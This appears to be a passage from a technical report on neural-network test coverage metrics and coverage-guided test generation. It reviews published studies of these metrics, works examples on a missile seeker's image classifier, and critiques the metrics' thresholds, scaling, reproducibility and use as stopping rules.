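Harel-Canada and colleagues measured neuron coverage on eight networks, using sets of 100 randomly chosen images. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran the complete standard test sets through five networks, including ResNet20, which classifies small colour photographs. The table shows how the threshold alone changed their figures. DenseNet121, another photograph classifier, is one of the eight networks in the average.

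| Threshold | ResNet20, 10,000 images | DenseNet121, 100 images | Average of eight networks, 100 images each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 96.5% | 85.6% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 12.9% | 22.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 0.75 | 14.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

None of these thresholds corresponds to anything the network does, except 0 before scaling, which is where a ReLU neuron switches between off and on. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, the neurons in the next layer use the exact output whether it is 0.74 or 0.76.

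Scaling affects the score just as much. If the tester in the example compared the unscaled activations with 0.75, the test set would cover five neurons instead of two, and the score would be 83% instead of 33%.

Scaling by layer and image also sets the highest activation in a layer to 1 and the lowest to 0 whenever they differ, however weak they are. An image of empty sky that produces activations of 0.03, 0.01 and 0 in a layer still covers one neuron at a threshold of 0.75. Conversely, one extremely high activation pushes the scaled values of the other neurons in the layer towards zero. In a layer with thousands of neurons, this could keep the score very low even when many of them respond strongly, and may partly explain DenseNet121's 0.2%.

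### What counts as a neuron

The seeker's classifier has only fully connected layers, in which each neuron receives every activation from the layer before. Most image classifiers also have convolutional layers, in which a small set of weights called a filter slides across the image. The filter applies the same weights at each position and produces a grid of activations called a feature map. For a 64-by-64 image, one filter can produce a feature map of 4,096 activations, and a tester may count the map as one neuron or as 4,096.

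Suppose an image produces activations of 0, 0, 0 and 3.2 at the four positions of a feature map, and the threshold is 0.75 with no scaling of activations. If every position counts as a neuron, the image covers one of four neurons, or 25%. If the tester averages the map into a single neuron, its activation is 0.8 and coverage is 100%. Guo and colleagues describe a third rule, filter coverage, which counts a filter as activated only if more than half of its neurons give positive outputs. Only one of the four does here, so coverage is 0%.

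The choice of what to count as a neuron can change which part of the network the coverage figure mostly reflects. Pei and colleagues list 1,560 neurons for DAVE-2, a network that steers a car, while Harel-Canada and colleagues list 82,669. The smaller total matches a count of one neuron for each of DAVE-2's 236 filters plus its 1,324 fully connected neurons. The fully connected layers make up 85% of the total under that method, but less than 2% if every position in every feature map counts as a neuron.

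Leaving out layers has a similar effect. Pei and colleagues excluded the fully connected layers of the image networks when they timed how fast their tool could reach 100% neuron coverage, because they found some neurons in those layers very hard to activate. For DAVE-2, that leaves the 236 filters, or 15% of the 1,560 units. Doing the same for the seeker's classifier would leave nothing to count.

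The output layer, by contrast, is very easy to cover. With scaling by layer, the output for the winning class always becomes 1, so a test set covers the whole layer once the network has predicted each class at least once. The seeker has only four outputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, so this adds little to its coverage, but ten of the 52 neurons that Ma and colleagues count in LeNet-1 are outputs.

### Neurons that never activate

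Neuron F stayed at zero for all three images. Its training range reaches 1.6, so at least one training image activated it, and the tester can look at that image to see what the test set lacks. If F had also stayed at zero for every training image, it might be a dead neuron, one that no realistic image can activate.

It is sometimes easy to prove that a neuron in the first hidden layer can never activate. If every pixel lies between 0 and 1, the neuron's largest possible sum is its constant plus all its positive weights. With weights of 2 and −3 and a constant of −2.5, the sum is at most −0.5, so the neuron outputs zero for every image. In deeper layers, a neuron's inputs depend on one another, and a proof usually requires formal methods.

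Usman and colleagues tested TinyTaxiNet, a small network that estimates how far an aircraft has strayed from a runway's centre line. At a threshold of 0, their 7,386 test images covered only 67.65% of its neurons. When discussing the network's low k-multisection score, they suggested that the simulated images might not exercise the neurons well. Dead neurons could also have contributed to the low neuron coverage, and the percentage alone isn't enough to distinguish the two causes. Running the 51,462 training images and listing the neurons that remained inactive would help separate them.

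A developer could delete dead neurons to make the network smaller, as Usman and colleagues suggest for neurons that tests never cover. Deleting F would raise neuron coverage in the example from 83% to 100% without any new tests. This would be a fair correction if F were dead, but if F responded only to a rare vehicle missing from the test set, deleting it would remove both the evidence of that gap and part of the network's ability to recognise the vehicle.

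### How quickly plain neuron coverage fills up

At a threshold of 0, a few ordinary images often cover nearly all neurons. In the eight networks that Harel-Canada and colleagues studied, 100 images covered between 95% and 96.5% of neurons in four networks and between 68% and 79% in the other four.

One reason is that each image activates a large share of the network. Pei and colleagues found that a single handwritten digit activated about 84 of the 268 neurons in LeNet-5, a larger relative of LeNet-1. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared 46. A second image therefore adds about 10 neurons if it shows the same digit and 38 if it shows another. Pei and colleagues took this as support for the measure, and it does show that neuron coverage rises more when the inputs are more varied. But a tester can check whether the test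 set contains every class by counting the labels.

The smallest reported test set is in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019), where two inputs generated by Pei and colleagues' tool brought LeNet-1 to 100% neuron coverage. Two were enough because most inputs activated all of the network's neurons. Sekhon and Fleming kept finding inputs that the network got wrong after coverage had reached 100%. Across three LeNet networks, 550 generated inputs averaged 98.5% coverage. Pei and colleagues reached 100% on all fifteen of their networks, starting from between 6 and 35 seed inputs, but they excluded the fully connected layers in the image networks.

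Sekhon and Fleming also report average coverage of 30.5% for ten random inputs on the three LeNets, at a stated threshold of 0. That is exactly the average of the three figures Pei and colleagues had published for a threshold of 0.75, so the stated threshold is probably wrong. Sekhon and Fleming also cite an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which 25 random images gave nearly 100% coverage. According to *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019), Sun and colleagues gave each inactive neuron a random value between 0 and 0.1, so the result does not measure the effect of the images alone.

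A tester can check for saturation by computing coverage for the first ten images alone. If those images already reach 95% coverage, a final figure of 97% provides very little information about the thousands that follow.

### What a report must state

Published coverage figures for the same kind of network differ widely. Usman and colleagues measured LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 on the same 10,000 handwritten digits used in two earlier studies. Pei and colleagues had used them to measure neuron coverage, and Ma and colleagues had used them for the DeepGauge measures. Each cell below gives the earlier figure, then the 2022 figure.

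| Measure | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 57.7%, 23.8% | 76.4%, 59.4% | 83.6%, 67.1% |
| K-multisection, k = 1,000 | 64.5%, 60.2% | 70.4%, 54.3% | 68.5%, 59.1% |
| Neuron boundary | 43.3%, 0.9% | 9.1%, 0.7% | 8.6%, 0.6% |

Some of the difference may be real, because the networks share a design but not their trained weights. Pei and colleagues' versions classified 98% to 99% of the digits correctly, and the 2022 versions 90% to 93%. The studies also count neurons differently. The 2022 neuron coverage percentages fit totals of 42, 138 and 258 neurons, each ten fewer than in the earlier studies, perhaps because the researchers left out the ten final outputs. The percentages don't show how much each cause contributed.

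In 2022, Usman and colleagues reported top-k coverage on LeNet-1 of 88.57% for k = 10 but 1.0% for k = 1,000, which conflicts with the measure's definition. A neuron among the ten most active is also among the thousand most active, so coverage cannot fall as k rises. Their software must have applied some other rule.

For another team to reproduce a figure, the test report has to include at least the following:

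- the exact version of the network, the test set and the software that computed the score
- the formula, with the threshold or k, and whether a neuron must exceed the threshold or only equal it
- the scaling method, and whether it works by image, by layer or by neuron
- the layers counted, the treatment of feature maps, and any neurons the team excluded as dead
- for measures that need training ranges, the images that set the ranges and any widening of them
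- the number of goals met and the total number of goals, alongside the percentage

Usman and colleagues also recommend recording how many test inputs meet each goal. They point out that almost every test exercises almost every neuron, so a neuron that was active once may still have had little testing. Two test sets could both score 95% even if one activates most neurons thousands of times and the other activates them only once or twice.

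If the measure needs ranges, each retraining also requires a new pass over the training data. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl warn in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that this makes structural measures computationally demanding, because developers retrain their models many times.

### Reading activations from the deployed processor

Recording activations is straightforward on a laboratory computer. Pei and colleagues used a standard feature of the TensorFlow software that lets a programmer treat any neuron's output as an output of the network. The missile's processor may have no such feature. To save time and power, the software that prepares a network for such a chip often merges the weighted sum and the ReLU step into one operation. The chip keeps intermediate results in its internal memory only until the next layer has used them, and it may output only the four class scores.

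The activation values may also differ. Small processors often store activations as 8-bit integers, which allow 256 levels. For a neuron with a range of 0 to 10.2, the levels are 0.04 apart, so an activation of 0.01 on the laboratory computer is rounded to zero on the missile. At a threshold of 0, the same image covers the neuron on the laboratory computer but not on the missile.

A test team could build a version of the deployed software that writes out the activations. But the extra outputs can prevent operations from being merged and change the timing, so the team would be measuring a slightly different program. A simulator that reproduces the chip's arithmetic exactly would avoid this, if the manufacturer supplies one. Otherwise, the practical choice is to measure coverage on the laboratory version and run the same images on the missile's processor to compare the class scores. Matching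 scores would support using the laboratory figure, but they would not prove that the same neurons were active. The test report should therefore name the hardware and number format used to record the activations.

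## Computing coverage of neuron combinations, layers and distance from the training data

A few ordinary images can activate nearly every neuron in a network without testing how the neurons act together. Since 2018, researchers have proposed stronger measures that count pairs of neurons, combinations within a layer or paths through the network, or that measure distance from the training data. High coverage is much harder to reach on most of these measures, but some of the targets may be impossible to meet, and one measure, Neural Coverage, has no maximum score.

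### Sign-sign coverage and its relatives

Under the MC/DC rule, tests must show each condition changing the decision by itself. Sun and colleagues apply this rule to neural networks by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions.

Of their four criteria, sign-sign coverage is the closest to MC/DC. It has one goal for each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers. A test set meets the goal if it contains two inputs for which:

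- the first neuron is on for one input and off for the other
- no other neuron in the first neuron's layer switches
- the second neuron is also on for one input and off for the other

The score is

SSC(T) = (number of neuron pairs that some two inputs in T cover) / (number of neuron pairs in neighbouring layers)

Sun and colleagues illustrate the rule with a small network that takes two numbers, x and y, and adds no constants to its weighted sums. The neurons in its first hidden layer, called P, Q and R here, have the weighted sums 4x + y, −2y and −x + y. Neuron S in the next layer computes 2P − 7Q + R from their outputs. A neuron counts as on if its sum is zero or more.

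| Neuron | Sum for input (0.1, 0) | Sum for input (0, −1) | Switches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.4, on | −1, off | yes |
| Q | 0, on | 2, on | no |
| R | −0.1, off | −1, off | no |
| S | 0.8, on | −14, off | yes |

P and S both switch while Q and R do not, so these two inputs cover the pair P and S. But S switched off because of Q, not P, since Q's rise from 0 to 2 lowered S's sum by 14. If only Q had changed, the sum would have been −13.2 and S would still have switched off. If only P had changed, the sum would have fallen to 0, which still counts as on.

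A condition in code is either true or false, so holding the other conditions fixed rules them out as causes. A neuron that stays on can still change its output by any amount, so a covered pair does not establish that one neuron independently affects the next, although Sun and colleagues describe sign-sign coverage as evidence of this. The example also relies on counting zero as on. Under plain neuron coverage with a threshold of 0, Q would be off for the first input, so it would switch too and the pair would not count.

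The other three criteria replace one or both of the switches with a large change in value.

| Criterion | First neuron | Other neurons in its layer | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | switches | none switches | switches |
| Value-sign | changes a lot without switching | none switches | switches |
| Sign-value | switches | none switches | changes a lot without switching |
| Value-value | changes a lot without switching | none switches | changes a lot without switching |

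The tester has to decide what "a lot" means. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the second neuron's value to at least double for sign-value coverage and to grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage, and they admit these choices were experimental. They set no minimum change for the first neuron, so two inputs that switch S but no neuron in the layer before it would cover S's pairs with all the neurons in that layer at once. This may help explain why their generated tests reached 100% value-sign coverage on nine of ten small networks, while sign-sign coverage ranged from 86.7% to 100%.

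The seeker's classifier has 600 × 300 + 300 × 100 + 100 × 4 = 210,400 neuron pairs, counting from the first hidden layer. To measure its sign-sign coverage, a tester must compare images two at a time, and 5,000 images make about 12.5 million comparisons. Most of these will cover no pairs, because many of the 600 neurons in the first hidden layer usually switch between two photographs, and the rule allows only one to switch.

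In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, the 2019 version of the same work, Sun, Huang and colleagues tested whether coverage rises as the test images become more varied. They started with the images of the digit 0 from a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits, then added the 1s, the 2s and so on. The zeros alone gave neuron coverage above 90% on all ten networks. Sign-sign coverage rose steadily with each new digit, and the complete test set still left most pairs uncovered.

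They concluded that sign-sign coverage can measure how many inputs are meaningfully different. But each new digit also added about 1,000 images, so the test set grew along with its variety. Comparing 1,000 images of one digit with 100 images of each digit would have separated the effect of variety from that of size. Test suite size causes the same difficulty in studies of code coverage.

Because ordinary images cover so few pairs, Sun and colleagues constructed inputs with a linear programming solver, which finds the best solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities. On networks with 182 to 378 hidden neurons, each call to the solver took 0.5 to 0.9 seconds on a laptop. At 0.9 seconds, one call for each of the seeker's pairs would take more than two days, and each call would probably take longer because the seeker's network is larger. Sun and colleagues got similar results when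 they kept only the ten pairs with the largest weights into each second neuron. Doing the same for the seeker would cut its goals to 4,040.

For VGG16, a much larger photograph classifier, they replaced the solver with a faster search that is not guaranteed to find a solution. They tried it on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs, each with a group of neurons as its first member. A report on tests that use either shortcut should state how many pairs were left out, since 100% coverage of the selected pairs could be coverage of only a small fraction of all pairs.

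### Combinations within a layer

DeepCT, which Ma and other members of the DeepGauge team proposed in 2018, borrows from combinatorial testing, the approach behind covering arrays. The tester picks a number t and considers every group of t neurons in the same layer. Each neuron is either on or off, so each group has 2ᵗ possible combinations. DeepCT has two main scores:

Dense coverage = (combinations reached, added up over all groups) / (2ᵗ × number of groups)

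Sparse coverage = (groups with every combination reached) / (number of groups)

The six-neuron network from the single-neuron examples has three pairs of neurons in each layer. At a threshold of 0, the tank, truck and bus images give these results for t = 2:

| Pair | Combinations reached | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | on-on, on-off | 2 of 4 |
| A, C | on-off, on-on | 2 of 4 |
| B, C | on-off, off-on | 2 of 4 |
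| D, E | on-on | 1 of 4 |
| D, F | on-off | 1 of 4 |
| E, F | on-off | 1 of 4 |

Dense coverage is 9/24, or 38%, and sparse coverage is zero. Plain neuron coverage for the same images was 83%. A third DeepCT score is the share of groups in which the images cover at least a chosen fraction of the combinations. With that fraction set to one half, three of the six groups meet it, so the score is 50%.

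Dense coverage for pairs can never be below 25%, because any single image, even a blank one, puts every pair into one of its four combinations. A score of 40% is therefore only 15 percentage points above the minimum. Full coverage may also be unreachable, because some combinations may be impossible. If neuron F is dead, no pair containing it can be completed, and two neurons that respond to the same feature may always switch together. The score does not show whether a combination is missing because it is impossible or because no test produced it.

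The seeker's classifier has 229,500 pairs of neurons within its layers, which gives 918,000 combinations. Groups of three give about 323 million combinations.

The DeepGauge team also proposed counting top-k neuron patterns. For each image, the tester lists the k most active neurons in every layer, then counts how many different lists the test set produces. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) tried this in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, with k = 10 on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. On every network, the number of new patterns equalled the number of images: 10,000 for the 10,000 test images, 10,000 for 10,000 images made by adding random noise to just 100 of the originals, and 100,000 for 100,000 such noisy images.

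### Neuron path coverage

Counting every combination treats all neurons as equally important to the result. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, tried to count only the neurons responsible for each decision. They compute neuron path coverage as follows:

1. Starting from the winning class score, divide the score among the neurons in the layer before according to their contributions, and work back through the network in this way. This method is called layer-wise relevance propagation.
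2. In each layer, select the neurons with the largest contributions until together they exceed a chosen share, α, of the class score. The selected neurons form the image's critical path.
3. Do this for every training image. Within each predicted class, sort the paths into k clusters of similar paths.
4. Merge each cluster into one typical path, keeping the neurons that occur in more than a chosen share, β, of its paths.
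5. For each test image, measure how similar its path is to every typical path of the class the network predicted, layer by layer. Divide the similarity scale from 0 to 1 into m equal ranges, called buckets, and record which buckets the test set reaches.

If the class score is 10 and α is 0.7, neurons contributing 5 and 3 are enough for a layer, since their total of 8 exceeds 7. The similarity in a layer is the number of neurons that two paths share, divided by the number in either. If a test image's path has four neurons in a layer, the typical path has five and they share three, the similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. The structural version of the score is

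SNPC(T) = (buckets reached) / (classes × k × layers × m)

A second version, ANPC, compares activation values instead. In each cluster, it finds the training image whose path is most like the test image's, then measures the distance between the two images' activations along the typical path. The tester must also choose the maximum distance that counts.

Xie and colleagues checked whether their paths contain the important neurons by setting the neurons on those paths to zero. Depending on the network and α, this changed the predicted class for 89% to 100% of training images. Zeroing all the other neurons changed it for at most 14%. The contrast is partly automatic, because setting a neuron to zero has no effect if its activation is already zero. The test supports the choice of neurons but does not show that the buckets are useful test goals.

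With four clusters per class and the 200 buckets that Xie and colleagues used, the seeker's classifier has 4 × 4 × 3 × 200 = 9,600 goals in its hidden layers. No test set can reach all of them, because the lowest bucket covers similarities above 0 and up to 0.005, but in the layer of 100 neurons, two paths that share even one neuron have a similarity of at least 0.01. Even if every goal were reachable, full coverage would need at least 800 images, since each image can reach at most 12 goals.

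Neuron path coverage also has more settings than the other measures. Xie and colleagues considered four values of α, four of β and three of k, or 48 combinations, before choosing the number of buckets. They selected values by repeating the zeroing test on the training data. The tester also needs the network's weights, which a manufacturer may be even less willing to supply than its activations.

### Surprise coverage

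Surprise coverage starts from the distance between a test image and the training data, judged by the network's activations. Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced it in 2019. The tester records the activations of a chosen layer, often the deepest, for all the training images, then gives each test image a surprise value. Three versions are common:

- The likelihood version estimates how rare the image's activations would be among the training images.
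- The distance-ratio version compares the image's distance from its own class with the distance between classes.
- The Mahalanobis version measures the distance from the average activations of the class, allowing for how widely they normally vary.

Suppose the seeker classifies a test image as a tank. The most similar tank image in the training data is 3 units away, and that training image is 6 units from the nearest training image of any other class. The distance-ratio surprise is 3/6, or 0.5. Higher values mean the test image is less like the class the network chose.

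Surprise values have no natural maximum. To turn them into coverage, the tester chooses an upper limit U and divides the range from 0 to U into m buckets:

SC(T) = (buckets that contain at least one test image) / m

If five test images have surprise values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 and 1.9, they reach all four buckets when U = 2 and m = 4. If the tester raises U to 4, they reach only two, and coverage falls from 100% to 50%. Yuan and colleagues found U and m awkward to tune separately, so they set only the bucket width and reported the number of buckets reached. With widths of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the same 10,000 test images on one CIFAR-10 network reached 489, 146 and 34 buckets that the training data had not.

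Because the buckets divide a single scale, their number does not grow with the network. But the measure ignores the direction in which an input differs from the training data. A tank in snow and a tank behind smoke could have the same surprise value, and the second would then add no coverage. Random noise can also raise the score. At a bucket width of 0.1, the 10,000 noisy versions of 100 images reached 307 new buckets on that network, about twice as many as the real test set.

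Yuan and colleagues concluded that surprise coverage responds to dissimilarity from the training data, not to diversity. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that the noisy images may be no less diverse, because they can still produce widely varying activations. Two of the five researchers, Kim and Yoo, helped invent surprise coverage. Even if the activations do vary widely, adding noise to a hundred scenes would not expose the seeker to any new terrain or weather.

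The list of surprise values would be more useful than the percentage for the first criterion in Manual 5000.101, because it shows whether most test images are close to or far from the training data.

Computing time depends on the measure. Yuan and colleagues timed several on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Neuron coverage took 2.3 seconds, the Mahalanobis version of surprise coverage 14.3 seconds, the likelihood version 37.3 seconds and the distance-ratio version 432.5 seconds. The distance-ratio version is slow because it compares every test image with the whole training set. On ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, it took more than 12 hours for a single test set.

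The Mahalanobis version instead needs a lot of memory. Yuan and colleagues' implementation stores one number for every pair of neurons in the network, separately for each class. For VGG16 on ImageNet, that is about 180 billion numbers, or some 720 gigabytes at four bytes each. For the seeker, it would be only 4 million numbers.

### Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues presented Neural Coverage (NLC) at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2023. They wanted a measure without thresholds or buckets, and drew up eight requirements for it, including that it use exact activations, account for how neurons vary together and need no settings. NLC uses a whole layer as its unit.

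NLC uses two standard statistics. The variance of a neuron is the average squared distance of its activations from their mean, so it is large when the activations are spread out. The covariance of two neurons is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. For a layer of m neurons,

NLC(layer) = (sum of the sizes of all m × m variances and covariances) / m²

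and the score for the network is the sum over its layers. "Size" means that minus signs are dropped. Each covariance counts twice, once in each order of the two neurons.

For the tank, truck and bus images, neurons A, B and C have variances of 0.67, 0.39 and 0.22, which add up to 1.28. Their covariances add 1.89, for a total of 3.17. Dividing this by 9 gives a layer score of 0.352. The second layer scores 0.163, so NLC for the network is 0.515.

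It is hard to say whether that number is high or low, because it is not a percentage. When Yuan and colleagues measured how much ordinary test sets added to the score from the training data, the increases ranged from 0.61 on one image classifier to 20,327.5 on another. If a developer multiplies all the weights and constants leading into a ReLU layer by 10 and divides the weights leading out of it by 10, NLC for that layer rises a hundredfold, even though the network gives exactly the same class scores.

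Differences in scale also affect how much each layer counts. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer accounted for more than 89% of the NLC score on every network they tested. They recommend reporting each layer separately, but one test set may then score higher than another in some layers and lower in others, which leaves no overall ranking.

Kim and colleagues also object to adding up the covariances, because layers whose neurons behave differently can have the same NLC. They give two examples of a three-neuron layer in which every neuron has a variance of 4. In the first, the middle neuron has a covariance of 1 with each of the others. In the second, the middle neuron varies independently and the other two have a covariance of 2. NLC is 16/9 for both.

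Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the table of covariances, which measures the volume the activations spread over. It is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. But a single dead neuron, whose variance is zero, makes the determinant zero for its whole layer, however varied the test images are. The determinant is also slower to compute, and they acknowledge that it would not solve NLC's more basic problems as a coverage measure.

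### What a stopping rule needs

A test team can use a measure to decide when to stop only if it has three properties:

- **It never falls when the team adds tests.** A new test cannot undo what earlier tests exercised.
- **It does not depend on the order of the tests.** Two teams with the same images should get the same score.
- **It has a known maximum.** Otherwise the team cannot tell how much remains.

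Branch coverage and neuron coverage have all three, but Kim and colleagues show that NLC has none. Suppose one neuron has activations of +10 and −10 for two test inputs. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. If the tester adds inputs with activations of +5 and −5, the variance falls to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The larger test set contains every input in the smaller one but gets a lower score. A ReLU neuron, whose activations cannot be negative, would give the same variances with activations of 20 and 0 for the first two inputs and 15 and 5 for the added ones.

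Variance can fall as inputs are added, so Yuan and colleagues updated the score only when new inputs raised it and otherwise ignored them. This prevents the score from falling, but makes it depend on the order in which inputs are processed.

| Order of the inputs | Final score |
|---|---|
| +5 and −5 together, then +10 and −10 together | 62.5 |
| +10 and −10 together, then +5 and −5 together | 100 |
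| +10, +5, −10, −5, one at a time | 72.2 |

To measure the effect of input order, Kim and colleagues fed complete test sets to three networks in 20 random orders. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest. On ImageNet, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%, and was largest on VGG16. Publishing a fixed order would make the score reproducible, but the choice of order would still be arbitrary. A developer could also try several orders and report the highest score.

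The update rule can also overlook useful tests. For a single neuron, a new input raises the variance only if its activation is more than about one standard deviation from the mean. Suppose a neuron in the seeker responds strongly to tanks and weakly to trucks. A vehicle that looks partly like both might produce an activation near the middle, which would not raise this neuron's variance. Yet the vehicle's classification may well be uncertain, which makes it a useful test.

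Yuan and colleagues do not offer NLC as proof that testing is complete. They write that they "do not strive to establish a 'maximal value'" for it, because nobody can yet eliminate wrong predictions. In their view, developers should raise the score as far as they can. They also argue that coverage of a network is not comparable to coverage of code, and that even 100% neuron coverage leaves many activation values and combinations untested.

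They do suggest that when the score stops rising, the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour. This is a weak reason to stop testing. If all the new images come from the same desert flights, the score may level off because the images are alike. Each image also affects the score less as the test set grows, because the score is an average over thousands of images.

Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could guide a program that generates tests, or help researchers compare test sets, apart from the problem of falling scores. They also dispute how Yuan and colleagues evaluated NLC against faults. Their mathematical objections don't depend on that dispute, and readers can check the main example by hand.

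Dividing a scale into buckets, as surprise coverage does, restores all three properties, but someone has to choose the buckets. Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure might avoid this choice, such as the volume of activation space that the tests cover. Such a measure could take a lot of computation, and it would not naturally give a percentage. For now, a coverage percentage depends partly on the settings the team chooses.

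### How the number of goals grows

Even a measure with a known maximum is a poor stopping rule if the maximum is too easy or impossible to reach. The table compares the number of goals for the seeker's classifier with the number for VGG16, which has 12,416 neurons if each feature map counts as one.

| Measure | Seeker's classifier | VGG16 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 1,000 | 12,416 |
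| K-multisection, k = 1,000 | 1 million | 12.4 million |
| Sign-sign coverage | 210,400 | 24.6 million |
| DeepCT, groups of two | 918,000 | 70.7 million |
| DeepCT, groups of three | 323 million | 184 billion |
| Neuron path, 4 clusters per class and 200 buckets | 9,600 | 12 million |
| Surprise coverage, 1,000 buckets | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Every activation pattern | up to about 10³⁰¹ | up to about 10³⁷³⁷ |

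The table omits NLC because it has no coverage goals. In the last row, each goal is one on/off pattern across all the neurons. Many of these patterns are probably impossible, but listing the possible ones would be impractical for a network of this size. Sun and colleagues call this criterion safety coverage and consider it computationally intractable. Even a test set that reached every pattern could miss wrong answers on other inputs that produce the same patterns.

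Images of a single digit were enough for more than 90% neuron coverage, which is a weak measure. With the strongest measures, nearly every image meets new goals, so the score keeps rising whether or not the images are useful. The CIFAR-10 test images each gave a new top-k pattern, but the same images added nothing to neuron boundary coverage on one of the networks. A reader who saw only one of these two results could conclude that every image was valuable, or that none was.

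In software testing, one criterion is stronger than another if completing the first guarantees completing the second. Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, if zero counts as on in both, because a neuron that switches must be on for one of the two inputs. But Kim and colleagues point out that there is no theoretical guarantee that a stronger criterion finds more faults, and that experiments have not settled the question.

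The problem is worse for transformers, the type of network behind current language models and some image classifiers. The widest layers of the base version of BERT, an early text transformer, contain 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons. For those layers alone, DeepCT would have 226 million goals for pairs of neurons, and NLC would require keeping 113 million variances and covariances up to date. Each neuron also produces a separate activation for every piece of the input, so the tester again has to decide what counts as one neuron.

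Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage criteria on transformer language models. They considered only criteria whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, because criteria with steeper growth would be infeasible to compute. In 26 of 33 configurations, coverage rose as expected with the diversity of the test set, and in 30 it rose with the variety of categories. The results of NLC+, the form of Neural Coverage they tested, varied with the order of the inputs. Overall, they judged the benefits low for the amount of computing required.

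## Generating tests to raise coverage, and what that does to the test set

A test team can raise its coverage figure by photographing more vehicles or by having a program generate images. Generating them is far cheaper, and Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage as part of a tool that does this. Such tools have exposed many errors in networks. But when Harel-Canada and colleagues generated images to raise neuron coverage, the images usually became less natural, and the test sets were seldom better at exposing errors.

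### DeepXplore: making similar networks disagree

DeepXplore needs at least two networks that do the same job. It starts from an ordinary image, the seed, that all of them put in the same class c, and changes the pixels to increase

(sum of the other networks' scores for c) − λ₁ × (one chosen network's score for c) + λ₂ × (activation of an idle neuron)

The tester sets λ₁, which controls how hard the tool pushes the chosen network away from c, and λ₂, which controls how much the idle neuron matters. With three separately trained versions of the seeker's classifier, the procedure would be:

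1. Take an image that all three networks label "truck", and choose one of the networks at random.
2. Pick a neuron that no test has activated so far.
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the total above would rise as each pixel got brighter.
4. Adjust the gradient to obey any constraints, such as "change all pixels by the same amount", and move the pixels a small step in that direction.
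5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until one network disagrees with the others, then save the image and update the list of covered neurons.
6. Continue with the next seed until coverage reaches the target the tester has set.

When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the image by hand. The method misses any mistake that all the networks share. Sekhon and Fleming ran the published code and found both shared mistakes and correct answers that the tool had reported as errors.

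DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements from 2,000 seeds for each of the fifteen networks. Those runs used both goals at once, so they do not isolate the coverage goal's effect. Pei and colleagues tested that separately on handwritten digits, with λ₂ set first to 0 (no coverage goal) and then to 1. Each cell gives the two results in that order.

| Run | Disagreements found | Neuron coverage | Average change from the seed |
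|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871, 776 | 69.4%, 70.6% | 237.9, 283.3 |
| 2 | 789, 680 | 66.7%, 67.8% | 194.6, 253.2 |
| 3 | 734, 658 | 68.9%, 70.2% | 170.8, 182.7 |

The coverage goal raised neuron coverage by about one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues argued that this was worthwhile because many disagreements can have one underlying cause, and because the images found with the coverage goal were more diverse. However, they measured diversity as the total difference in pixel values between each new image and its seed. In this experiment the tool could only brighten or darken the whole image, so a larger difference mostly means a larger change in brightness.

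### DeepTest: fog, rain and shifted cameras

In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) removed the need to compare several networks. They tested three networks that steer a car from camera images, transforming the images in nine ways: changing brightness, changing contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotating, blurring, and adding artificial fog or rain.

The search applies two randomly chosen transformations to a seed image and keeps the result only if it activates a neuron that had not been activated before. It tries transformations that have already worked before trying others, and each image it keeps becomes a starting point for further changes. After a set number of failures, it moves on to another image. The table compares this search with applying single transformations to the same 100 seeds, which produced 7,000 images. The activation threshold was 0.2.

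| Network | Seeds alone | Single transformations | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur (convolutional part) | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo, part 1 | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Rambo, part 2 | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo, part 3 | 97% | 97% | 98% |

The guided search needed only 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. It also applied several transformations to the same image, so some of its advantage may come from heavier editing rather than the guidance.

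Tian and colleagues detected errors without new labels by assuming that a car should steer much the same in fog as in clear weather. They compared the network's steering angle for the altered image with the human driver's angle for the original, and counted an error when the squared difference was more than five times the network's average squared error on unaltered images.

This rule gave 6,339 errors: 4,448 from fog, 741 from rain, 330 from single simple transformations and 820 (13%) from the guided search. The researchers checked the errors by eye and judged 130 to be false alarms. The false-alarm rate was 5.6% for the guided search and 1.5% for everything else, perhaps because the right steering angle can change after an image has been shifted and rotated several times.

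Retraining Epoch on foggy and rainy images cut its average squared error in fog from 0.18 to 0.10. This improvement is useful, but it came from simulating weather, and the images were not selected for their coverage.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

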